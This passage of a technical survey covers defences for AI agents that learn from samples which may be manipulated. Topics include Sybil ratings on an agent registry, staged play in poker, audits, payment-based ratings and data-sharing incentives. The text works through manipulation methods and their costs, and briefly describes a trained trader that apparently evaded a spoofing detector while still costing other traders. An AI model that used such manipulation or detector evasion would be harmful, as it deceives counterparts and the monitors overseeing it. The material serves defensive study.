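| Agents with a recalculated score | 164 | 154 | 2,677 |
| Median change in score after removal | -11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Mean change in score after removal | -10.9 | +11.5 | +5.2 |

On Ethereum, the flagged ratings mostly inflated scores, so removing them lowered the median score by 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain, they mostly depressed scores. On Base, removing them hardly changed the median but raised the mean by about five points.

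The flagged accounts often behaved in ways that would be odd for independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, one group of 20 reviewers submitted 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of that blockchain's total, and 73% of the group's ratings were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers gave 90 ratings to three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100. By following payments through a smart contract, the researchers also found 80 accounts on Base that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts were never active again.

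A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that someone attacked the agent. If a group gives nearly everyone a 70, it will pull down any agent that other reviewers rate at 90, whether or not anyone intended this. The registry also stores different kinds of measurements in the same field, such as ratings out of 100, yes/no answers recorded as 1 or 0, and revenue in dollars. An agent with one rating of 90 and one "yes" would have an average of 45.5. If the "yes" came from a flagged account, removing it would raise the average to 90, even though the "yes" was positive.

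The registry's plain average is also easy to move. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and each rating is limited to a maximum M, the number of top ratings needed to raise the average to a target t is

n × (t - m)/(M - t)

rounded up. Ten ratings that average 80 would need ten more ratings of 100 to reach 90. The median agent on each blockchain needs only one. In practice, the registry accepts values up to 10³⁸, so a single extreme entry could reduce even the most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, to zero. The earlier bound on the damage from added samples limits what each record can contribute, but here there is effectively no such limit. A median would be far more resistant, because an adversary would have to control about half of the ratings to set it at will.

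### What the ratings reveal about harm

The blockchain records which account submitted each rating, what the score was and where the account's first money came from, but not who controls the account. Shared funding links reviewers to each other but not necessarily to the owner of the agent they rated, so it doesn't prove self-review.

On Ethereum, the choice of targets makes deliberate inflation more plausible, because a manipulator who wants customers would concentrate on agents that customers can hire. Flagged ratings affected 81% of the rated agents that had a valid registration file and offered a service, but only 9% of those with no registration file. Among agents in the first group with a recalculated score, the flagged ratings had raised the median by almost 16 points. But on Base, flagged ratings reached at least 94% of agents in every category, including 98.5% of those with no registration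 file. This looks more like automated mass rating than an attempt to win business for particular agents.

There is little sign that the ratings come from paying customers. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of digital payment used by x402, a common payment system for agents. This doesn't prove that the other ratings are false, since a reviewer might have used a free service or paid in another way. But among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.05, which would be surprising if both measured the quality of the service.

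Nobody has measured whether false ratings changed anyone's choice of agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* leaves measuring losses to future research, but it finds that posting a rating on Base costs about $0.003 in fees, while the median agent with identifiable payments had received $0.70. An attack could therefore be worthwhile, but the payments don't show that customers consulted the ratings before they paid. Many of the rated agents could not have earned anything from a better score, because they offered no service.

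### How detection errors bias the estimates

A detector's error rates determine what the share of flagged records means. Let s be the probability that the detector flags a manipulated record, and f the probability that it flags an honest one. If a share x of all records is manipulated, the detector flags

sx + f(1 - x)

of them. Fabre and Challet's test flagged 31% of large orders. If it caught every fake order but also flagged 30% of honest ones, only about 1.4% of large orders would be fake. If it never flagged an honest order but missed half of the fake ones, the true share would be 62%. Fabre and Challet had no confirmed cases of spoofing from which to estimate s and f, so the figure of 31% is compatible with both.

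The result also depends on the assumed size of the spoofer's genuine order. The actual size is unknown, so the test uses $100 in every case. A spoofer with a larger genuine order would gain more from the same fake offer at the same risk, so the test would have flagged more orders if it had used a higher value.

In a simulation, the experimenter knows which traders are spoofing and can therefore measure a detector's errors. Byrd trained neural networks to detect spoofing from sequences of 20 consecutive actions by the same trader. In a test on roughly 520,000 sequences, about 17,000 of them from spoofers, the version he chose wrongly flagged 36 sequences and missed one spoofing sequence. It used only whether each action was an order or a cancellation, and whether the trader was buying or selling. A similar network that was given only prices and quantities missed more than 90% of the spoofing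 sequences.

Investigators with public order data can't match this result, because they don't know which orders come from the same trader. The near-perfect score also applies only to variations of one spoofing program. Byrd warns that his detector can only discourage behaviour it recognises. When he used it to guide a learning trader away from spoofing, the detector's average output, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.755 to between 0.04 and 0.07. He concludes that the trader made a profit without learning to spoof. Yet the slower order-book traders lost about $85,000 a day each, around 50 times as much as with the honest trader. The guided trader may have found a way to mislead them that the detector did not recognise.

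The ERC-8004 study may have flagged honest reviewers and missed Sybil ones, and it had no confirmed cases to check its flags against. Unrelated customers may have received their first currency from the same exchange, or from a platform that sets up accounts for its users. The study describes no step that excludes exchanges' ordinary accounts, so its method could mistake these customers for one party. It would then overstate both the share of Sybil reviewers and the number of agents left without ratings. Even a few errors could matter, because the average rated agent on Ethereum has only two ratings and the average reviewer on BNB Smart Chain has rated 57 agents.

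The method also misses manipulators whose accounts have separate sources of funding. Their ratings stay in the recalculated score, so the method underestimates the inflation. Suppose an agent has two honest ratings of 60 and four false ones of 100, for an average of 86.7. If the method finds only two of the false ratings, the recalculated score is 80 and the measured inflation is 6.7 points, although the true inflation is 26.7.

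Finally, the score changes cover only agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings. These made up 40% of the affected agents on Ethereum, 10% on Base and 4% on BNB Smart Chain. The other affected agents had no unflagged ratings from which to estimate an honest score.

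## Defence by caution: limiting what a wrong opponent model can cost

An agent that cannot tell which of its samples to trust can still limit its losses if they mislead it. Researchers who wrote poker programs encountered this problem early. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) describe an opponent that plays one way for a while to trick a learner, then exploits the learner's response. They call this the "get-taught-and-exploited problem", a term from earlier work.

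Matching pennies illustrates the problem. Suppose the learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent has shown heads 80% of the time. A learner that predicts this pattern will continue always shows heads, for an expected payoff of 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6 per round. If the opponent was showing heads to mislead the learner, it now switches to tails, and the learner loses 1 per round until it revises its prediction enough to stop showing heads.

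### Playing without an opponent model

The simplest remedy is to ignore the pattern. A learner that shows heads and tails with equal probability averages 0 whatever the opponent does. This even mix is both its maximin strategy and its equilibrium strategy, which coincide in two-player zero-sum games. In any such game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game, which is the average payoff when both sides play perfectly. The learner needs no samples to play this strategy, so nobody can lower the guarantee by planting, hiding or staging them.

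However, the learner also averages 0 against an opponent that really shows heads 80% of the time. Ganzfried and Sandholm give the example of a poker player who always folds. The best reply is to raise every time, but an equilibrium strategy sometimes folds its own bad hands and gives away money.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured how much a player can lose by tailoring its strategy to the wrong opponent. They used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds that is small enough for a computer to analyse completely. Against 24 flawed opponents, a player that knew each opponent's exact strategy and tailored its own to exploit it would win an average of 1.17 chips per hand more than equilibrium play guarantees. But a new opponent could win up to 6.11 chips per hand from a player using one of these tailored strategies.

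### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm explain why it is not safe for a learner to risk money it has already won to exploit its opponent. A player who is $50 ahead after 50 rounds seems to have nothing to lose by risking $1 in each of the next 50, but the opponent may have played perfectly all along and been unlucky.

Two rounds of matching pennies can show this loss. Suppose the learner plays the even mix in the first round and, if it wins, always shows heads in the second. An opponent that knows this rule shows tails in the second round. The learner wins the first round half the time and then loses 1 in the second. Otherwise it plays the even mix again and averages 0 in the second round. Since the first round also averages 0, the learner loses an average of 0.5 over the two rounds, although it never risked more than it had won.

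In 2011, Ganzfried and Sandholm concluded that no learner could deviate from equilibrium to exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game. They disproved this claim in 2015, as Jeary and Turrini recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023). A learner can do both if it counts the opponent's mistakes and excludes its own luck. Such a mistake, called a gift, is a move that reduces the opponent's average payoff against the learner's equilibrium strategy.

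The learner keeps a running allowance k, which starts at zero. After each round it updates the allowance:

new k = old k + (expected payoff of its strategy against the opponent's move) - (value of the game)

The learner may play a best response to its opponent model only if the exploitability of that response is at most a limit k. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium strategy. In poker, it also assumes that the opponent would have played any other cards as well as possible, so it never counts on a mistake it has not seen the opponent make.

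Suppose that the opponent in matching pennies has a third move, Concede, which gives the learner 0.5 whatever the learner shows. The value of the game is still 0, because a sensible opponent never concedes. If the opponent concedes twice, k rises to 1, and the learner can risk showing heads for certain in one round. If the concessions were a trap and the opponent answers with tails, the learner loses 1 and k returns to 0, so the opponent has only won back what it lost by conceding.

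Ordinary matching pennies has no such move. Heads and tails both earn the opponent an average of 0 against the even mix, so neither is a gift. The allowance stays at zero, and a safe learner never exploits the opponent that shows heads 80% of the time. The opponent can teach the learner this pattern without losing anything on average, so the learner cannot count it towards the allowance.

The guarantee depends on knowing an exact equilibrium, but two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, is far too large to solve exactly. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety against the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the learner starts with. The 2024 paper *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* states that existing methods are often vulnerable to deceptive opponents and proposes a similar standard, under which adapting to an opponent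 must not make a strategy more exploitable. Neither standard requires the learner to fix weaknesses already in its starting strategy.

A learner can also accept a small loss in exchange for more freedom. In an earlier method by McCracken and Bowling, described by Jeary and Turrini, the learner adds a small amount to its allowance each round, such as 1/t in round t. These additions total about 5.2 over 100 rounds and 9.8 over 10,000, so the average permitted loss per round falls from about 0.05 to 0.001 but never reaches zero in a finite game.

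### Believing the model with probability p

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced a different compromise in 2007 in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. The learner assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the learner most. The learner's best strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an equilibrium strategy at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1.

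In matching pennies, let h be the probability that the learner shows heads, where h is at least one half. Under the model with 80% heads, the learner expects 0.6 × (2h - 1). An opponent that does its worst always shows tails, and the learner then expects -(2h - 1). Weighting the two cases by p and 1 - p gives

(2h - 1) × (0.6p - (1 - p)) = (2h - 1) × (1.6p - 1)

The second factor is negative when p is below 0.625, so the learner should keep to the even mix. Above 0.625, it should show heads every time, which earns 0.6 if the model is right and -1 in the worst case. At exactly 0.625, all mixes between these two strategies score the same. The best strategy in this game changes abruptly at 0.625 because every 0.6 of expected gain exposes the learner to a possible loss of 1.

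The trade-off between profit and exposure is better in poker, because a poker strategy covers hundreds of situations, and in some of them the learner can profit from an opponent's habit without exposing itself much. Li and Huang calculated restricted responses to a player who calls too often, using an exact model of that player. At p = 0.5, the response earned 46% of the largest possible gain with 6% of the exploitability of a full best response.

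### Letting the evidence set p

A single value of p does not reflect how much the learner has observed at each decision point. After 1,000 hands, for example, the learner may have good evidence of how an opponent reacts to a raise but almost none of how the opponent plays a rare pair. Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (2009) addressed the case where information about the opponent may be inaccurate or incomplete. A data-biased response sets p separately for each decision point, with higher values where the learner has more observations.

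Suppose a learner in matching pennies sets p = n/(n + 30) after n observations. With a record of 80% heads, p passes 0.625 after 50 observations. More generally, this learner always shows heads once the opponent has shown at least 31 more heads than tails, and plays the even mix while the lead for heads is smaller. Ganzfried and Sandholm's poker program weights its observations in a similar way when it builds its opponent model, as if it had already seen a fixed number of hands in which the opponent played the equilibrium.

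An opponent that knows the rule can show heads for 31 rounds, losing nothing on average against the even mix. It then shows tails, wins 1, and brings the lead back to 30. The learner returns to the even mix, the opponent shows heads to bring the lead back to 31, and the cycle repeats. Over 100 rounds, the learner loses 35. The opponent doesn't need to hide its behaviour or alter a record, much as in the earlier game of Left, Right and Pass.

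Planted samples also raise p. Suppose the learner has 20 genuine observations, half of them heads, so p is 0.4, too low for it to act on any pattern. A forger who adds 31 records of heads changes the apparent rate to 80% and raises p to 0.63, so the learner starts to show heads. If the forger also adds one record of heads for each genuine tails that follows, the lead of heads over tails never shrinks and the learner loses 1 in every round. The learner could discount records that may be forged before counting them, but it would need a rough estimate of the forgery rate.

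Confidence can outrun accuracy even if nobody interferes. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, analyses a common method that compares a few candidate strategies and favours those that fit the observations best. In his example from rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the three candidates play rock, paper and scissors with these probabilities:

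| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Third | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Over many rounds, the learner becomes certain that the first candidate is correct, although it is wrong. The best response to that candidate is to play scissors every time, which the learner expects to win 0.2 per round. But it only breaks even, and an opponent that noticed could play rock and win every round. Ganzfried's own method avoids this error if the observations are informative enough, but he proves this only for opponents whose strategy never changes.

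### Checking the strategy before playing it

Li and Huang's method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, separates the evidence about the opponent from the limit on losses. In their main experiment, an agent played 800 hands of Leduc hold'em against each opponent and reconsidered its strategy at six points along the way. Each time, it went through the following steps:

1. It counted the opponent's actions in 12 kinds of situation and calculated a range of plausible frequencies for each action.
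2. It treated a habit as real only if the whole range lay more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
3. It built an opponent model with the smallest deviation that fitted the range.
4. It calculated restricted responses to this model for several values of p.
5. It worked out how much a perfectly informed opponent could win from each complete strategy, and rejected any strategy that could lose more than 0.15 chips per hand.

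The final step does not use the opponent model, so a false model can lead the agent to choose an unprofitable strategy, but not one that exceeds the limit.

The next table gives averages over 24 opponents, with 10 runs against each. The gain is in chips per hand over the last fifth of the match, relative to what equilibrium play guarantees.

| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
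| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Confidence-scheduled restricted response | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Full best response, but only after test hands prove profitable | 0.034 | Not certified |

Li and Huang emphasise that their agent earned 6.2 times as much as the method in the last row. That method exploited 11 of the 24 opponents, compared with 13 for their agent. But the method never switched to a full best response against any of the 12 opponents whose weaknesses were small and spread over many decisions, and it kept paying for test hands while it waited. A fixed p of 0.5 did almost as well as the schedule and happened to stay below the limit. On a subset of six opponents, though, a fixed p of 0.7 produced an exploitability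 of 0.248, which an agent that never checks its exploitability would not have detected.

The agent still captured only 18% of the possible gain, partly because small habits take a long time to confirm. According to Li and Huang, distinguishing a frequency of 28% from one of 10% takes about 1,000 observations, and 800 hands provide at most 155 observations of any one kind of situation. In a larger version of Leduc, they tested the agent against three opponents with serious but rarely visible weaknesses. A perfect response would have won at least 1.30 chips per hand from each, but the agent won nothing extra because it never saw enough hands to act.

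### Tests against opponents that mislead

Li and Huang tested their agent against deliberate deception. One opponent played with an obvious weakness until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best possible reply. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, while a version without the limit lost 1.25, and more than 3 in some hands. Another opponent calculated a perfect reply to every new strategy the agent adopted. It won 1.79 chips per hand from the version without the limit, 128 times as much as from the agent with it. In similar tests across Leduc, its larger version and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, none of the 36,000 hands broke the guarantee by more than a small allowance for calculation error.

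The limit applies to each hand, so it does not protect the agent's total the way a running allowance does. At 0.15 chips per hand, the agent could lose an average of 120 chips over 800 hands and stay within the limit. In the test with the obvious weakness, it lost about seven chips.

Li and Huang didn't test planted records, but the limit should hold against those too, because the agent calculates it from the rules of the game. The limit would fail if someone falsified the payoffs, as in the attacks on offline datasets, because the agent would then check its strategy against the wrong game. The calculation also has to cover every possible line of play, and Li and Huang leave full-size poker to future work.

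Two other poker agents from 2026 learned to exploit opponents without any such limit. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trained a neural network to predict an opponent in Leduc and move away from equilibrium play when the opponent seemed weak. Against 12 opponents it had not met in training, the agent gained an average of 0.106 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand over equilibrium play. The gain reached 0.821 against the wildest opponent, but against a player who called slightly too often, it did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play.

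Caen and colleagues describe their agent, StratFormer, as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because it did only 0.050 worse against an equilibrium opponent. This is a weak test of safety. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads breaks even against an opponent who chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability, but anyone who notices the habit can win every time. Caen and colleagues do not report how much a fully informed opponent could win from StratFormer. All their test opponents followed fixed strategies, and none tried to mislead the agent.

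In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a network that reads the full record of earlier hands. In Leduc poker, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the weak opponents it had trained against, and 0.54 when the researchers hid that record. About half its winnings therefore depended on the record, which an opponent could try to manipulate. It came close to breaking even against equilibrium play. The network also trained against earlier versions of itself, which could adapt, but the test opponents did not react to its play. The least predictable of them, in an even simpler poker game, switched between wild betting and constant folding every 50 hands.

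### When both sides could gain

In a zero-sum game, expecting the worst is reasonable because whatever hurts the learner helps its opponent. Shen and How (2019) point out in *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* that agents in more general games need to reason about what the others will actually do. For example, a business partner who wants more deals may have no reason to betray the agent.

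In the choice between Trust and Refuse, the maximin strategy is always to refuse. An agent that follows it never loses anything, but forgoes an average of 0.7 per deal when its counterpart honours 90% of deals.

A restricted response is less strict but still demands a lot of confidence. If the counterpart follows the 90% model with probability p and otherwise betrays the agent, Trust is worth

0.7p - 2(1 - p) = 2.7p - 2

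which is positive only when p is above 74%. A limit on the expected loss per deal is worse. If the agent may lose at most 0.15 per deal in the worst case, it can trust only 7.5% of the time, because each betrayal costs 2. With the honest counterpart it then earns about 0.05 per deal and forgoes more than nine-tenths of the possible gain.

A running allowance suits this situation better, but it cannot start at zero, because an agent with no allowance would refuse every deal, receive no gifts, and never build one. Suppose the agent starts with an allowance of 5, the most it is prepared to lose. It adds 1 for each honoured deal, subtracts 2 for each betrayal, and trusts as long as at least 2 remains. A counterpart that honours 90% of deals has about a 2% chance of ever using up this allowance, so the agent collects nearly all of the 0.7 per deal. If the agent starts with 2, the chance rises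 to 22%, mostly because one early betrayal ends the relationship.

The same rule limits what staged behaviour can achieve. A counterpart that honours 20 deals and then betrays the agent can take back the 20 the agent has earned, plus at most 5 more. If later deals are larger, the agent has to check that the possible loss on the next deal is within the remaining allowance, or one big betrayal could exceed the limit.

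The agent can also consider what the counterpart would gain by betraying it. In 2017, Damer and Gini proposed a method for non-zero-sum games in which the agent sets its confidence in a prediction and the worst-case loss it will tolerate. The resulting strategies aim to do well against both the predicted behaviour and an opponent that pursues its own interests. If the counterpart earns more by honouring deals, such an agent has a reason to trust it even if the record is worthless. But the agent then relies on knowing the counterpart's payoffs, which the counterpart may misrepresent.

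A loss limit for each counterpart also depends on the agent being able to recognise a counterpart that returns. Someone who can open 100 accounts could take 5 from the agent with each, or 500 in total.

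## Defence by checking samples against their source

To decide whom to trust, an agent has to check its evidence, because a loss limit doesn't help with that decision. Four separate things can be wrong with the evidence.

| Question | A possible check | What the check catches | What can still mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the named source produce the sample? | A signature, or confirmation from the customer | Planted samples | Hidden records, staged behaviour |
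| Is the record complete? | An independent list of all deals | Withheld records | Staged behaviour, sham deals |
| Are the samples representative? | A random draw from the complete list | A biased selection | Staged behaviour, sham deals |
| Will the behaviour continue? | The counterpart's incentives or its program | Staged behaviour | False payoffs, a program that changes later |

The second and third questions differ because a record can be complete without being representative. A website may store every deal but put the honoured ones on the first page. A counterpart may also have honoured 100 deals worth $10 each, which is little evidence of how it would handle one worth $10,000.

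### What an audit can find

Take the file with 100 genuine records and 51 forged ones, in which the forgeries made a bad counterpart look acceptable. Suppose the agent picks records at random, contacts the customer named in each, and always learns whether the deal took place. The probability that eight such checks miss every forgery is

(100/151)⁸

or about 4%. It is slightly lower if the agent never picks the same record twice. The size of the file hardly matters, so eight checks would do just as well with 5,100 forgeries among 15,100 records.

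The audit is weaker if some of the supposed customers are accomplices. If each check exposes a forgery only half the time, eight checks have a 23% chance of missing them all. Altered records are also harder to find, because an adversary needs fewer of them. In a file of 100 records, changing 17 betrayals into honoured deals was enough to mislead the agent. Eight reliable checks have a 23% chance of missing all 17 alterations, and the agent needs 17 checks to reduce that chance to 4%.

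An audit also lets the agent estimate the forgery rate, which it cannot do from the file alone. Measuring the counterpart's true honour rate takes more work than detecting fraud. An estimate with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points requires 25 genuine records, and the agent would have to check about 38 records to find that many.

The same audit does not detect withheld records of betrayals. The filtered website showed 50 honoured deals and 20 of the 50 betrayals, and all 70 records would pass. To discover the missing 30, the agent has to start from a list of deals and look for the matching records. If it has a list of all 100 payments, there is only about a 6% chance (0.7⁸) that eight randomly chosen payments will all have matching records. The list has to come from somebody other than the website's operator, who could remove the same deals from both the list and the website.

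### Signatures and escrow

Digital signatures make it easy to check that a record is authentic. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK* how the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system for deals between AI agents, uses signatures. Two agents negotiate and sign a proof of agreement. The protocol then holds the payment and the finished work in escrow while a third agent, the evaluator, judges whether the work meets the terms. The protocol releases or returns the payment depending on the verdict.

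The signatures stop an outsider from inventing a deal between two other parties, but one person can still open two accounts, sign for both and record a sham deal. Escrow protects a buyer even if the seller's record is misleading, but the buyer then depends on the evaluator. Mao and colleagues warn that attackers may target the evaluator instead.

Many agents have traded without escrow or verification. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in transactions between agents on one platform that offered neither. A public blockchain gives agents a complete list of the payments made on it, but that list doesn't include deals settled elsewhere or show what the buyers received.

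### Ratings built from payments

Forging a rating costs almost nothing, but paying an independent business costs the forger real money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore rates AI service providers from payments alone. The researchers, from the payments company Circle, collected 66.1 million payments made through x402 between 23 March and 26 August 2026, in which 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers a total of $6.1 million. The median payment was one cent, so an evaluator with a minimum fee of a dollar would cost at least 100 times as much as a typical purchase.

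Anduin gives each buyer its own ratings of providers. Suppose a buyer has paid provider K and is considering provider N. Anduin finds other buyers who have paid both and treats the payments as pipes that lead from the buyer to K, from K to these other buyers, and from them to N. Each pipe can carry as much as its payment, and N's rating is the total amount that can flow from the buyer to N.

For example, say the buyer has paid K $4. A second buyer has paid K and N $8 each, and a third has paid them $1 each. In the strictest version, N's rating is 4, because only $4 can flow out of the first buyer. Another version calculates the flow through each of the other two buyers separately and adds the results, giving 4 + 1 = 5. The last version multiplies the first buyer's $4 by the number of other buyers who have paid both K and N, here two, giving 8.

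A dishonest owner of N can open any number of false accounts and have them pay N, since the money comes back. But each account also has to pay a provider that the buyer already knows, and the owner doesn't get that money back. All the false flow has to pass through these outside payments, so a false rating of m dollars costs at least m dollars in all three versions, no matter how many accounts the owner opens. If Anduin instead counted the buyers who had paid both K and N, each false account would need only two tiny payments.

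Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings by using payments from the 90 days up to 21 June to predict which new provider each of 813 buyers would pay next. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank its own provider first, or in the top 25, on all 813 buyers' lists, which contained 381 candidates on average.

| Rating rule | Next provider ranked first | Cost of top place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
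|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers who paid N | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers who paid both K and N | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, strictest version | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, separate flows | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, multiplied capacity | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Ramji and colleagues prefer the version with multiplied capacity, which predicts about as well as counting shared customers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 cost equals 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days, or about $10 per buyer. But a place in the top 25 costs only 68 cents per buyer, which may be enough if an agent reads the whole list before choosing. An attacker could also target only the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, and reach the top of its list for $291.

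These costs apply only if the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already knows. An attacker might reduce them by first selling the buyer a cheap, genuine service under another name. Payments from false accounts to that service would then return to the attacker, who would lose only the transaction fees. An attacker who needs the services of honest providers anyway would also lose less than the table shows.

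Payments are an imperfect measure of quality too. Anduin predicts which provider a buyer will pay next, not whether the buyer will be satisfied, and a disappointed customer's payment counts as much as a happy one's. About half of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. Buyers without purchases and providers without customers get no ratings. If several agents share a wallet, Anduin mixes up their histories.

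### When an identity is easy to replace

A provider with satisfied customers and an accurate rating can still decide to cheat the next customer. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) treat reputation as capital that attracts business. In their model, its value depends on how good the ratings are and how long a history supports them. At each point, the provider can keep working honestly, or it can take a share of the money customers have entrusted to it, in which case it loses its reputation and starts again from a worse position.

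Suppose an established provider earns $100 a week more than a newcomer, rebuilding a reputation takes ten weeks, and a new identity costs $50. Cheating then costs the provider $1,050 in lost income and fees, so it gains by cheating only if it can take more than that. If rebuilding took two weeks, the threshold would fall to $250.

A better reputation gives a provider more to lose by cheating, but it also leads customers to entrust it with more money. Gatta and colleagues point out that reputation can therefore tempt a provider to cheat as well as deter it from cheating. If the amount it could take grows faster than the value of its future business, the most trusted provider may have the strongest reason to cheat.

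A market can make replacing an account more costly by tying accounts to verified people or firms, or by giving newcomers little business until they have a long record. The second method also holds back honest newcomers. The market can also require a deposit that the provider forfeits if it cheats. In the example with two weeks of rebuilding, a deposit of $800 would raise the threshold back to $1,050. But honest providers have to tie up the same money, and Gatta and colleagues find that this cost can affect how much effort they put into their work. Someone also has to establish that the provider cheated before it loses the deposit.

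### Verifying a claim with a few trusted samples

Sometimes an agent can obtain a few samples it trusts, for example by making its own purchases, while the other side holds far more data. Computer scientists study this as an interactive proof, in which a verifier with little data questions a prover who knows everything but may lie. In *Verification of Statistical Properties*, Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) show that the number of trusted samples the verifier needs can depend heavily on what the prover claims.

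Suppose a data seller claims that a trader's orders cluster at certain prices and are far from evenly spread over a million possible ones. A guessing game can test this. In each round, the verifier secretly tosses a coin. If it comes up heads, the verifier sends the seller the price of a genuine order, and if it comes up tails, a price picked at random from the million. The seller has to say which it was. If d is the total variation distance between the trader's orders and an even spread, the best possible guess is right with probability

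(1 + d)/2

The seller can guess right 95% of the time if d is 0.9, but nobody can do better than 55% if d is 0.1. Suppose the verifier plays 20 rounds and accepts the claim if at least 15 guesses are right. An honest seller with d = 0.9 almost always passes, while a seller whose data have d = 0.1 passes at most about 6% of the time. The test uses about ten genuine orders, regardless of how many prices are possible.

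The opposite claim, that the orders are evenly spread, is much harder to verify. Chiesa and Gur proved in 2018 that the number of trusted samples must grow with the square root of the number of possible values, or roughly 1,000 samples for a million prices. The verifier needs as many samples as it would without a prover, because it could work out an honest prover's answers from the claim alone.

For other claims, an untrusted prover does save the verifier work. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) recounts a result by Herman and Rothblum about quantities such as how many different values occur in the data. If there are N possible values, the verifier needs almost N samples to estimate this number without a prover, but only about √N to check a prover's answer, ignoring smaller factors.

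These methods suit behaviour with many possible outcomes. An agent that only wants a counterpart's honour rate can estimate it directly from its trusted samples. The samples must also be drawn at random from what the trader really did. Canonne and colleagues suggest that a seller could commit to its dataset in advance and then release a few records from it. But if the seller had already deleted some orders, the proof would apply only to those that were left.

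### Comparing each report with the others

When no trusted samples are available, a platform can compare the reports with each other. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, designed a scoring rule for people who contribute data to a common pool. Rewarding them for the amount of data would encourage fabrication, so the rule uses each contribution to predict the others' data and penalizes the contributor by the squared error of the prediction.

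A simplified version with yes/no records shows why this rewards honesty. Suppose a customer has seen a counterpart honour five deals and betray five, and that all honour rates were equally likely beforehand. From these records, the platform predicts that the counterpart honoured 50% of the deals in the other customers' reports. If the customer adds ten invented honoured deals, the prediction rises to 16/22, or about 73%. When the other customers have many records and report them truthfully, the expected penalty is about 0.019 for the honest report and 0.071 for the padded one.

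The honest report does better because the platform already makes the best prediction the customer's real evidence allows, and any change to that evidence makes the prediction worse. More genuine records reduce the expected penalty further. Clinton and colleagues prove this for general data when the platform knows how likely different distributions were beforehand, and prove an approximate version for when it does not. In their tests with text and images, adding data fabricated by simple statistical models or generative AI increased the penalty.

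The proof assumes that everyone else is honest. If most of the other reports come from Sybil accounts that claim a 90% honour rate, a customer who truthfully reports 50% receives the larger penalty. The platform also needs enough data to compare each report with, a problem that *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (2024) addresses. The penalty must also exceed whatever the counterpart might pay for a false report.

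Clinton and colleagues also assume that everyone's data come from the same distribution. A counterpart could break this assumption by treating most customers well and betraying a few. The victims' reports would then look suspicious although they are true.

### Simulating the opponent

If the opponent is a program, the agent may be able to run it to find out what it will do next, which records of past behaviour cannot show with certainty. In Kovařík and colleagues' example of Alice and the company Bobble, Bobble's AI assistant defects 7% of the time in the cooperative equilibrium. A simulation costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 if the assistant would have defected, so at this rate the expected saving equals the cost. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, while both would get nothing if she walked away.

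Cheaper simulation makes Bobble defect less often but does not make Alice simulate more often. If a simulation costs $1,000, Bobble defects only 1% of the time, and Alice still simulates five times out of six, because at that rate Bobble has no reason to defect more or less often. If a simulation costs more than $20,000, Alice never uses it.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where lack of trust is the only obstacle, simulation that takes few enough resources makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players. By their definition, a game is of this kind if both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium were the simulated player able to openly commit to an action. In a zero-sum game, simulation can help only the player who uses it, so the opponent has no reason to hand over its code.

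Simulation can also make both sides worse off. Suppose two people can start a business that would earn each of them 100, and one would protect their share with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it and steal the money, but a wrong guess leads to prison, so they don't try. If the potential thief can easily simulate how the partner chooses a password, the theft becomes safe. The partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

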